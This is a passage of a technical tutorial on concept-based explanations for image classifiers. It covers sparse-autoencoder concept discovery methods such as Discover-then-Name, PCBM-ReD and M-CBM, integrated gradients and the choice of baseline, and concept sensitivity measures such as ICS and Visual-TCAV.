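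A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which turns the activations $a$ into a list $h$ of hidden units, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the constants $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit is either off or positive. The training loss is

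$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \lVert a_n - \hat a_n \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h_n \rVert_1 \Big)$$

The loss uses no labels. Its first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and its second penalises the sum of the hidden values, which pushes most of them to zero.

Each hidden unit has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations. Suppose the toy backbone from the previous section has an autoencoder with three units, whose decoder vectors are (1, 1) for stripes, (0, 2) for hooves and (1, 0) for grass, and no constants. The activations (3, 1) equal 1 × stripes + 2 × grass, with hidden values that add up to 3. They also equal 3 × grass + 0.5 × hooves, with hidden values that add up to 3.5, so the penalty is lower for the combination with stripes. Two activations can represent three concepts here because no image needs all three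 at once.

The loss does not refer to human concepts. Sparse units often correspond to something a person can name, but this is an empirical finding, and each unit still needs a name.

### Three ways to use discovered concepts

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP's image network and use its hidden units directly as concept scores. The names come from CLIP's text network. A decoder vector lies in the same space as CLIP's word vectors, so each unit $j$ gets the word whose vector points most nearly the same way:

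$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v} \; \cos(d_j, t_v)$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder vector, $t_v$ is CLIP's vector for the word $v$, and $v$ ranges over the 20,000 most frequent English words. Rao and colleagues train the autoencoder once, on a general image collection, then fit a separate head for each of four classification tasks. With a small CLIP backbone, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.9%, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. On CIFAR-100 it was 67.5%, compared with 70.3%. These heads could use more than a handful of concepts per decision.

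In a user study, people found the images that activated a hidden unit more consistent with one another than those that activated one of CLIP's own units. The images were less consistent for units whose decoder vector was far from every word, and some of these units had no recognisable theme. Other units had a clear theme but a poor name. Two units were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary fixed the names. Removing "bridge" from the vocabulary instead produced "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges.

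In at least one case, the concepts were good enough to use for editing the model. On a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture had the expected background, Rao and colleagues kept only the concepts related to birds. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land and from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water. This was a better result than Enouen and Galhotra's users got by removing concepts from post-hoc CBMs.

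PCBM-ReD, the January 2026 method of Gong and colleagues, also runs a sparse autoencoder on CLIP activations, but only to find candidates. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, describes the images that activate each unit most. A second language model condenses the descriptions into short concepts and scores them, with high marks only for concepts that are visible, help to tell classes apart and do not describe the background. From the survivors, the method selects a set $C$ whose CLIP word vectors $c_j$ can best rebuild the image activations:

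$$\min_{C} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \min_{\beta_n} \Big\lVert a_n - \sum_{j \in C} \beta_{nj}\, c_j \Big\rVert^2$$

Trying every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that reduces the error most. It skips any concept whose vector is a weighted sum of the vectors already chosen. The concept scores are the weights of the sparse reconstruction described in the previous section.

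The final concept vectors come from words, so a bad description of a unit gives a useless concept rather than a mislabelled one, provided that CLIP matches those words to the right pictures. PCBM-ReD's accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the same activations. Accuracy fell when Gong and colleagues took the concepts from a different image network, which supports matching concepts to the backbone. However, these results are not at a matched NEC. PCBM-ReD limits the number of concept scores per image but not the number of head weights, so NEC would count nearly every concept for every class.

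The two methods just described need a CLIP backbone. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, work with ordinary classifiers. They find concept vectors by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's activations as a sum of shared vectors without any negative numbers, and use the cosine similarity between activations and vector as the concept score. Before the head, a selector keeps only the $k$ largest scores of each image:

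$$\pi(s) = \text{TopK}_k(s - o)$$

where $o$ holds a learned offset for each concept and all other scores become zero.

Schrodi and colleagues count a concept as active if its score is not zero and it has a weight for any class. By this stricter count, an ImageNet prediction involved an average of 42 concepts in their selective model, 3,019 in VLG-CBM and 4,238 in Label-free CBM. VLG-CBM's count is high even though its NEC was 5 in this comparison, because each of the 1,000 classes has its own five or so concepts, and all of them affect which class scores highest. The selective model's accuracy was 79.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and 75.0% on birds, compared with 76.7%. VLG-CBM was slightly less accurate on ImageNet (78.8%) and slightly more accurate on birds (75.4%).

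The selective model presents its concepts as image crops, without names. Schrodi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, another multimodal model, to name them, but many of its descriptions were poor, especially for concepts that were abstract or not tied to an object. The researchers corrected the poor descriptions by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of concepts.

### Mechanistic CBM

De Santis and colleagues published Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) in March 2026. Like the three methods above, it takes its concepts from the network, but it then trains the concept projection on surrogate labels, as VLG-CBM does. It works with any backbone.

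The first step is to train a sparse autoencoder on the backbone's activations for the task's own images. The autoencoder had 512 hidden units for birds and skin lesions, and 8,192 for ImageNet. Each extra unit adds labelling work later. No single set of training settings worked for all three datasets, so this step needs some human oversight.

Many hidden units turn out to be dead, meaning that no training image activates them, or nearly dead. To decide which rare units to remove, De Santis and colleagues feed the rebuilt activations into the original classifier's last layer and measure how much of its performance survives:

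$$R = 1 - \frac{L(\hat a) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

$L(a)$ is the classification loss with the real activations, $L(\hat a)$ the loss with the rebuilt ones, and $L(0)$ the loss with all activations set to zero. $R$ is 1 if the rebuilt activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they are no better than zeros. The cutoff is the highest one at which removing the rarest units lowers $R$ by no more than about one percentage point. After this pruning, $R$ was 89% for birds, 99% for skin lesions and 98% for ImageNet.

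GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then names each remaining unit. It receives the 10 images that activate the unit most, with the relevant region highlighted, and 10 images that don't activate it. Five of the non-activating images are random, and the other five are those most similar to the activating images, so that the name must capture what distinguishes the concept. For example, if the unit responds to a black mask across a bird's eyes, similar birds without the mask help to rule out "small grey bird". The prompt forbids class names. An automatic step then merges names with nearly identical meanings, leaving 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

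At this point one could attach a head to the hidden units, as Rao and colleagues do. De Santis and colleagues decided against it because "a concept name is only a hypothesis" about what the unit does, and such hypotheses are hard to check. If a unit called "black mask across eyes" really responds to any dark patch on a pale head, an explanation would show the name next to a number that measures something else. They therefore train a new concept projection on labels for the name, which ties the score to the name but loosens its tie to the original network's unit.

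For each concept, GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images. Up to 500 activate the unit strongly, and an equal number don't activate it, again half random and half similar. The model sees the images in grids of 25, together with a reference grid of the 25 images that activate the unit most strongly, and marks the concept as present or absent in each image. This takes about two minutes and costs about $0.14 per concept, or roughly $370 for ImageNet. Labelling one image at a time was more accurate in a test on birds but would have cost $9,250.

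Most pairs of image and concept have no label, so the loss has to ignore them. With $\Omega$ for the set of labelled pairs, the projection minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(n,i) \in \Omega} \text{BCE}\big(\sigma(s_{ni}),\, z_{ni}\big)$$

where BCE is the same binary cross-entropy as in VLG-CBM and $z_{ni}$ is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Positive labels get extra weight if they are rare. Finally, De Santis and colleagues freeze the projection and train a sparse linear head on all training images, with the elastic net penalty set to reach a chosen NCC.

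The result allows simple checks of individual predictions. In one case the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, and the explanation listed "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the lesion did not have. Setting that concept's score to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

### Accuracy at equal sparsity

De Santis and colleagues compared the methods at an average of five contributing concepts. The skin-lesion dataset, ISIC2018, has seven classes. They changed VLG-CBM to check every image for every concept, because the original version could nearly match the unmodified network's accuracy even when the concepts were random words. The changed version needed too much computation to run on ImageNet.

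| Model (NCC = 5) | CUB (birds) | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12% | 64.55% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

M-CBM is the most accurate bottleneck in every column but trails the original network by 3.0 percentage points on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. Longer explanations narrow the gap, which averages 2.5, 3.9 and 2.5 points over six explanation lengths from 5 to 30 concepts. Discover-then-Name's low figures are partly due to its dependence on CLIP, which had no special training on birds or lesions, whereas the other methods used networks trained on each task.

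M-CBM's lead depends on leaving out the original VLG-CBM. At an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues report accuracies of 75.8% on birds and 73.2% on ImageNet for VLG-CBM, while M-CBM reaches 72.5% and 71.2%. Leaving VLG-CBM out is reasonable, since we can learn little about the concepts from accuracy that persists when random words replace them all. But it means these rankings depend on which kinds of leakage a comparison excludes.

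Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the model that names and labels the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell by 2.3 points on birds, 5.4 on skin lesions and 15.4 on ImageNet. InternVL3.5 tended to give different units similar, generic names, so the merging step left only 1,768 concepts for ImageNet.

### Missing concepts and guessed names

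If a language model writes the list of concepts first, some of them may be impossible to read from the backbone. De Santis and colleagues tested how well each method's projection predicts its own labels on new images. On bird images, the average AUROC was 0.90 for M-CBM and 0.62 for the modified VLG-CBM. The worst tenth of VLG-CBM's concepts averaged 0.46, slightly below random guessing. Concepts taken from the backbone are evidently easier to learn from it. However, the two methods' labels came from different models, and errors by the object detector may explain part of the difference.

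Concepts taken from the network carry a different risk, because their names are inferred from a few pictures. In the skin-lesion model, some units were given names about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting slightly altered the appearance of the skin around a mole, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change. If images are then labelled according to such a name, a projection trained on those labels can be accurate even though the network never used the concept.

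Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how common weak units are. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 hidden units on a CLIP backbone and gave each unit two scores. The interpretability score measures how closely the unit's activity across images matches that of its best-fitting concept name. To score steerability, they showed LLaVA, a multimodal model that uses the same backbone, a blank white image, set the unit to a high value, and asked for a one-word description. The score is high if the answer is close in meaning to the unit's name. Raising the "dishwasher" unit produced the answer "dishwasher", but raising the "rubble" unit produced "shadow".

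Only 18.8% of the units were above average on both interpretability and steerability, and 36.3% were below average on both. These averages are for this one autoencoder, so a below-average unit is not necessarily useless. About 39% of units were above average on interpretability and 44% on steerability, so if the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both. A unit with a fitting name is therefore only slightly more likely than others to influence the output in the way its name suggests.

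Making the autoencoder large did not guarantee that it covered every concept either. It had units for 96% of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, the collection PCBM used, but lacked 27% and 45% of the concepts in two larger lists drawn up for ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. A dermatologist who wants an explanation in terms of blue-whitish veils may find no unit for them.

Kulkarni and colleagues respond by combining the two approaches in one model, CB-SAE. They keep the 30,000 units with the best combined scores and add a small concept bottleneck for the concepts on the user's list that these units lack. They train the bottleneck on CLIP's scores, using the cubed similarity from Label-free CBM. With LLaVA, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and steerability on the blank image from 0.203 to 0.250. Most of this gain comes from discarding weak units, because the retained units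 alone average 0.238 and 0.252. The added concepts are easier to interpret (0.323) but harder to steer with (0.219) than the retained units.

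## How do integrated gradients measure a concept's contribution to a class?

The zebra model has a linear head, so each concept's contribution to the logit is easy to read off. Stripes contribute 3.0 and hooves 0.2. An ordinary classifier may have several nonlinear layers between its activations and its logits, in which case a concept has no fixed weight. Integrated gradients (IG) can handle this case by tracking how the output changes as the input moves from a reference point, called the baseline, to its actual value.

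### The formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG for the inputs of a network. Write $F$ for the output to explain, such as a logit or a probability, $x$ for the actual input and $x'$ for the baseline. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

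As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how much input $i$ changes from one end to the other. If the inputs are pixels and the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are increasingly bright versions of the photograph.

In practice, a program computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and takes the average:

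$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{j}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

The average is worth computing because the gradient at the input alone can be misleading. Take a network with one input:

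$$F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

$F$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, although $F$ would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ fell to 0. On the path from the baseline 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so

$$\text{IG}(2) = (2 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\, d\alpha\right) = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

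This levelling off is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, gradually brightened 30 ImageNet photographs from black. For most of them, the probability of the predicted class had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the hidden layers saturated too. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of and above the camera, but blacking out those areas raised the camera's probability from 0.994 to 0.997.

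### The axioms

The 2017 paper justifies IG by properties that an attribution method should have, because its authors found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a strangely behaving network. They start from two axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test in the example above.
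- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however differently they compute it. IG passes because it depends only on the gradients of $F$.

IG also satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A small step along the path changes $F$ by the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times its movement. $\text{IG}_i$ is the sum of input $i$'s terms over all steps, so the attributions add up to the total change in $F$ from the start of the path to the end. If the computed attributions don't add up to this change, the approximation needs more steps.

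Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy all three properties and can give different attributions. The straight line has the advantage of being the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that are interchangeable in $F$ and have the same value as each other, both in the image and at the baseline.

### From pixels to hidden layers and concept scores

The formula also works for inputs other than pixels. We can split the network at a hidden layer, treat that layer's activations $a$ as the inputs and write the rest of the network as $F(a)$. The path then runs through activation space, and there are two common ways to choose it.

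Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the straight line between images and follow what it does to the hidden layer. As the photograph brightens, its activations trace a path $a(\alpha)$, which is usually curved. The attribution of hidden unit $j$, which they call its conductance, is

$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{d a_j(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

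For any single layer, the conductances add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline image. Chen, Wu and colleagues derive the same formula in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) by treating IG as an integral along a curve.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with gradient times activation, a measure that needs less computation. They used each measure to pick the most important filters (groups of units that respond to one pattern across the image), then trained small classifiers on those filters alone to tell five ImageNet classes apart. Over four such tasks, accuracy was 68.9% with the top 5 filters by conductance and 56.9% with the top 5 by gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 87.8% and 84.4%. But when they switched filters off one at a time, gradient times activation predicted the fall in the logit better, with a correlation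 of 0.92 against 0.79. They consider that test biased because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient.

The simpler path is a straight line in the hidden layer, which De Santis and colleagues use in *Visual-TCAV*. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) draw the line between concept scores instead. They rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, $a \approx \sum_i s_i c_i$, pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and apply IG to the scores $s_i$ with a baseline of zero and 30 steps. Completeness still holds, but the attributions add up to the output for the rebuilt activations, so they leave out anything the network uses that the concept vectors miss.

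Implementation invariance is a weaker guarantee when integrated gradients are applied to a hidden layer. Two networks can classify every image identically but have quite different hidden layers, and their hidden units will then get different attributions. The axiom guarantees only that attributions don't depend on how a network implements the function from the chosen layer to its output.

### With a linear head, IG is weight times score

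In a post-hoc CBM, the head takes the concept scores directly, so $F$ can be the logit of class $k$:

$$F(s) = z_k = \sum_i u_{ki}\, s_i + b_k$$

The derivative with respect to $s_i$ is the weight $u_{ki}$ at every point of the path, so the integral is trivial:

$$\text{IG}_i = (s_i - s'_i) \int_0^1 u_{ki}\, d\alpha = u_{ki}\,(s_i - s'_i)$$

With a baseline of zero, a concept's contribution is its weight times its score, which gives the 3.0 and 0.2 in the zebra model without any gradients. So for the logits of a linear head, IG adds only the choice of baseline to the weights and scores. The path doesn't matter because the result depends only on its endpoints.

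*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that several attribution methods agree on linear models when the baseline is zero. These include gradient times input and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the fall in the output. Fel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for concepts read from a network's next-to-last layer. (Their appendix has a stray factor of ½ in the formula for IG, which would make the attributions add up to half the correct total.) They also prove that, at this layer, these methods are optimal in tests that delete or insert concepts and measure the effect on the logit. This is weak support for the methods, because deleting a concept from a linear model lowers the logit by exactly weight times score, which is the same quantity as the attribution.

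For the logits of a linear head, the identity gives the exact answer with one multiplication per concept, which can save a lot of computing. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), comparing two networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes took roughly 20 hours, and the IG step, with 30 points per path, took 11.5 of them. The head weights also stay constant when the attribution continues down to the pixels, as in *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), so each concept's heatmap is multiplied by its head weight.

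A probability is not linear in the scores, but for a model with a single yes-or-no output this changes little. Let $F = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $z$ is the logit, with value $z'$ at the baseline. The derivative with respect to $s_i$ is now $\sigma'(z)\,u_i$. Only the factor $\sigma'(z)$ varies along the path, and it is the same for every concept:

$$\text{IG}_i = u_i\,(s_i - s'_i) \cdot \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')}{z - z'}$$

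The fraction is positive because the sigmoid always rises, so the signs and ranking of the concepts don't change. If the zebra model had a single sigmoid output, the probability would rise from 0.5 at the zero baseline to 0.961. Stripes would contribute 0.432 to that rise and hooves 0.029, still a ratio of 15 to 1. With three or more classes and a softmax, the attributions also depend on the weights of the competing classes, by amounts that vary along the path, so the ranking can change.

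The attributions also depend on how the model computes its concept scores. For example, reconstructing the zebra image's activations from the two concept vectors gives scores of 3 for stripes and −1 for hooves. A head with weights 1.7 and 1.9 on these scores produces the same logit as before for every image, but IG from zero now gives stripes 5.1 and hooves −1.9. Hooves counted towards "zebra" in the earlier explanation and count against it in this one, although the classifier is the same. Both pairs of attributions add up to 3.2, so completeness can't be used to decide which is right.

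### Where IG does add something

IG becomes useful when concepts interact. Suppose a head multiplies two concept scores, $F = c_1 c_2$, so that the output is high only if both concepts are present. At the point (2, 1), the gradient is (1, 2), because the derivative with respect to each concept is the value of the other. Gradient times input gives 2 · 1 = 2 for the first concept and 1 · 2 = 2 for the second. These add up to 4, although $F$ is only 2. Occlusion also gives a total of 4, since removing either concept lowers the output by 2.

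The path from zero to (2, 1) runs through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, so IG gives

$$\text{IG}_1 = 2 \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 1 \int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$$

These attributions add up to 2, as completeness requires. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that the factors of such a product always share the credit equally when the baseline is zero.

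The equal split is a reasonable convention. Raising $c_1$ first and $c_2$ second would credit the whole output to $c_2$, because the output doesn't change until $c_2$ rises. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, averages over all such orders. It agrees with IG for a product, but not necessarily for other functions. If $F$ is the smaller of two scores, 1 and 3, IG from zero gives all the credit to the score of 1, while Shapley–Shubik splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

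Even when a network is nonlinear, IG may give no more information than gradient times input. In some networks, including those that use only ReLU activations and have no bias terms, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. The gradient is then constant between zero and the input, so IG from a zero baseline equals gradient times input, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes.

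### Which baseline means "concept absent"?

Every attribution in this section is relative to a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the result. The zebra image has a score of 2 for stripes, with a weight of 1.5, and a score of 0.5 for hooves, with a weight of 0.4.

| Baseline scores (stripes, hooves) | Stripes | Hooves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| (1.9, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

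The second baseline could be the average scores for a collection of striped things without legs. Stripes contribute most to the zebra class when the baseline is zero scores, but hooves contribute slightly more than stripes when it is this average. Both attributions are correct, but they measure contributions relative to different baselines, so an attribution is hard to interpret without its baseline.

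For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a near-zero model output, such as a black image. However, a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how this affects skin cancer diagnosis, where black is strongly associated with melanoma but a black baseline assigns no importance to a black lesion. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls any fixed colour questionable and favours inpainting, which fills the missing region with plausible content.

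A baseline that looks empty to a person may not be neutral to the network. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested this on a small network that classifies bars as vertical or horizontal. The network gave a black image a 62% probability of showing a vertical bar, and a white image 100%. Random noise images averaged 60%, but only because the network gave some of them a high probability of "vertical" and others a high probability of "horizontal".

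With concept scores, zero is the obvious candidate for "absent", but in PCBM a score of zero doesn't mark the line between absent and present. Schrouff and colleagues propose baselines made for a particular concept. Their "concept-occluding" baseline moves the activations along the concept vector $v$ until they reach the boundary of the classifier that defined the concept. A more general version subtracts a chosen amount:

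$$a' = a - \lambda v$$

The whole path then runs in the concept's direction, so by completeness the concept's attribution is $F(a) - F(a')$, the difference between two predictions. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because a small value makes every concept look unimportant, while a large one can make every direction look relevant.

Removing one concept at a time also counts shared information twice. In the zebra model, subtracting 2 times the "stripes" vector (1, 1) from the activations (3, 1) leaves (1, −1). This reduces the stripes score to zero, but it also lowers the hooves score from 0.5 to −0.5, and the logit drops by 3.4. Removing only hooves from the original activations lowers the logit by 0.95. The two drops add up to 4.35, more than the whole logit of 3.2. Each drop satisfies completeness for its own baseline, but the list of concepts as a whole does not.

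Schrouff and colleagues also tried a baseline at which a yes-or-no model is undecided. For the last layer they take the nearest such point, so the path always runs straight towards the model's decision boundary. With $w$ for the last layer's weights and $v$ for a concept vector of length 1, the attribution becomes

$$\left(\frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 \big(F(a) - 0.5\big)$$

The formula depends on the image only through its predicted probability. Two images with the same probability therefore get the same attribution for stripes, even if only one is striped. Because of the square, a concept vector and its opposite also get the same value. A baseline with a neutral prediction is therefore a poor substitute for one that lacks the concept.

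Many researchers use several baselines to avoid depending on one. Expected gradients, for example, averages IG over baselines drawn from the data, which *FRInGe* (2026) credits with more stable results in practice. With a linear head, though, this average is the same as IG from a single baseline at the mean score, since

$$\text{mean of } u_{ki}(s_i - s'_i) = u_{ki}\,(s_i - \text{mean of } s'_i)$$

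So the choice remains, and it is now a choice of which images to average over.

### Activations that no image produces

The baseline (1, −1) may also be impossible for any image to produce, because many networks apply ReLU to the layer where the concepts are read, which rules out negative activations. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their concept-specific baselines are not guaranteed to match any image. Even a matching image may not show what one expects. When they moved the activations past the boundary where the concept classifier's output flips, they found that an image visually identical to the original could produce the new activations, and the model's prediction for it did not change.

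Points on the integration path can be unrealistic even if both endpoints come from real images. For example, there may be no image that produces the activations halfway between those of a zebra and those of an empty field. This is harmless for a linear head, because the path doesn't affect the result. But if the layers above the concepts are nonlinear, IG's average includes gradients at these unrealistic points, where the network wasn't trained to behave sensibly. Conductance avoids impossible activations by following a path of actual images, but most of them are dim versions of the photograph, which may also be unlike the training data.

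A baseline closer to the image shortens the path. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes counterfactual baselines. Ideally, such a baseline gets a neutral prediction and differs from the scan only in the features that caused the scan's prediction. It might show the same tissue without the lesion, for example. This gives "absent" a clear meaning, but someone has to generate the baseline image, and the explanation depends on its quality.

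### From single images to a whole class

IG explains one image at a time. To say how much stripes matter for zebras in general, one has to combine the values for many zebra images, and the usual way is to average them. With a linear head, the average attribution is

$$\overline{\text{IG}}_i = u_{ki}\,(\bar s_i - s'_i)$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the mean score of concept $i$ over the class. If the baseline is that same mean, every concept averages exactly zero. A class-level ranking therefore needs a baseline from outside the class, such as the mean over all images.

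Positive and negative contributions cancel in an average. Suppose "grass" contributes +1 to the zebra logit in half of the images and −1 in the other half. Its average contribution is 0, the same as for a concept that has no effect on the logit. Averaging the absolute values would give 1, which shows that the concept matters but not in which direction. In Schrouff and colleagues' bar network, orientation contributed about +50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones. Averaging over all images would have hidden the one concept that decides the prediction, but averaging each class separately keeps it visible.

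The TCAV score does not solve this problem. A concept that raises the logit in half of the images and lowers it in the other half scores 0.5, as if it were irrelevant. Because the score ignores magnitude, it can also make an irrelevant concept look important. The bar network hardly used colour, since changing a bar's colour altered the output by about 0.001 on average. Colour's TCAV score was still significant in two of three layers, whereas the averaged IG values for colour stayed close to zero.

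Fel and colleagues keep more detail by counting how often each concept has the highest attribution in an image. For lemons, peel texture ranked first in 90% of the images. They also measure the network's accuracy on each group of images that share a top concept. The network correctly classified only 40% of the images where "pile of round, yellow objects" ranked first, a weakness that an average attribution over all lemons would not reveal.

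## How are integrated gradients used to find the concepts a trained network relies on?

An ordinary classifier has no concept scores, so explaining its logits through concepts requires linking the concepts to its activations without removing or replacing any layers. Some researchers choose a concept first and estimate how much it contributes to a class. Others use IG to find important units or directions, then work out what they represent.

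### IG along a concept vector

Schrouff and colleagues joined IG to concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2021. Their measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), is

$$\text{ICS}(a, a') = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the class's output, $a'$ holds the baseline activations and $v$ is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The first factor measures how far the activations have moved in the concept's direction. The integral is the directional derivative from TCAV, averaged over the whole path instead of taken only at the image. A concept gets a large score only if the image shows more of it than the baseline does and the output responds to it.

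ICS does not satisfy completeness. In the zebra model with a zero baseline, each concept's score equals the drop in the logit from removing that concept alone (3.4 for stripes and 0.95 for hooves), so the total again exceeds the logit. ICS would satisfy completeness if the concept vectors were at right angles to one another and spanned the activation space, but vectors for human concepts rarely meet either condition.

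To test ICS against known answers, Schrouff and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same images for different tasks. On the red and green bars from the previous section, one network classified orientation and the other colour. On BAM, a dataset of objects from 10 classes pasted onto scenes from 10 classes, one network identified the object and the other the scene. An object concept should matter to the object network but not to the scene network, so a good measure should give it clearly different scores in the two.

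TCAV mostly gave irrelevant concepts scores of 0 or 1 instead of the neutral 0.5, and these scores could flip from one to the other when Schrouff and colleagues resampled the example pictures. Averaged ICS scores stayed close to 0 for irrelevant concepts and were positive for relevant ones.

This result depends on well-learned concept vectors. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of example pictures from 30 to 0.1 per activation, the difference in ICS between the two bar networks fell from 45 to 15 percentage points. In larger networks with few examples, ICS could drop below 0.1% even for concepts that mattered. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the examples helped in most layers.

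A low ICS can mean that the network ignores the concept or that the vector represents it poorly. In a network trained on ImageNet, TCAV gave the class "basketball" a score of 1 for ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those for concepts with shuffled labels. However, the classifier behind the race vector was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the game concepts, so the race result may reflect a poor vector. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the result does not prove the network unbiased.

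### A user study

Schrouff and colleagues also showed 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners 40 images each and asked them to guess whether a network would label each image "zebra". One group got only basic facts about the network, a second also got the average ICS scores for the class (a global explanation), and a third got both the averages and the scores for each image (local explanations).

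| Explanation | Participants | Correct guesses | Agreement (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Global | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Global explanations alone did not help, and may have hurt slightly. This is not very surprising, since all 40 images were shown with the same averages and many of the images were unusual.

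The gain from local explanations is harder to interpret. A concept's ICS depends on how much the class's output rises above the baseline, so the scores partly reveal the answer. A participant who sees only zeros can guess "not zebra" without understanding why the network decided that way. On the 11 images that the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, and this increase was not statistically significant.

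### Visual-TCAV

De Santis and colleagues designed Visual-TCAV to show where in an image a convolutional network detects a concept, which ICS does not show, and how much that concept contributes to the network's output. In these networks, a layer's activations form a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of values for how strongly one pattern appears at each position, and $A_{pi}$ is the value of map $i$ at position $p$.

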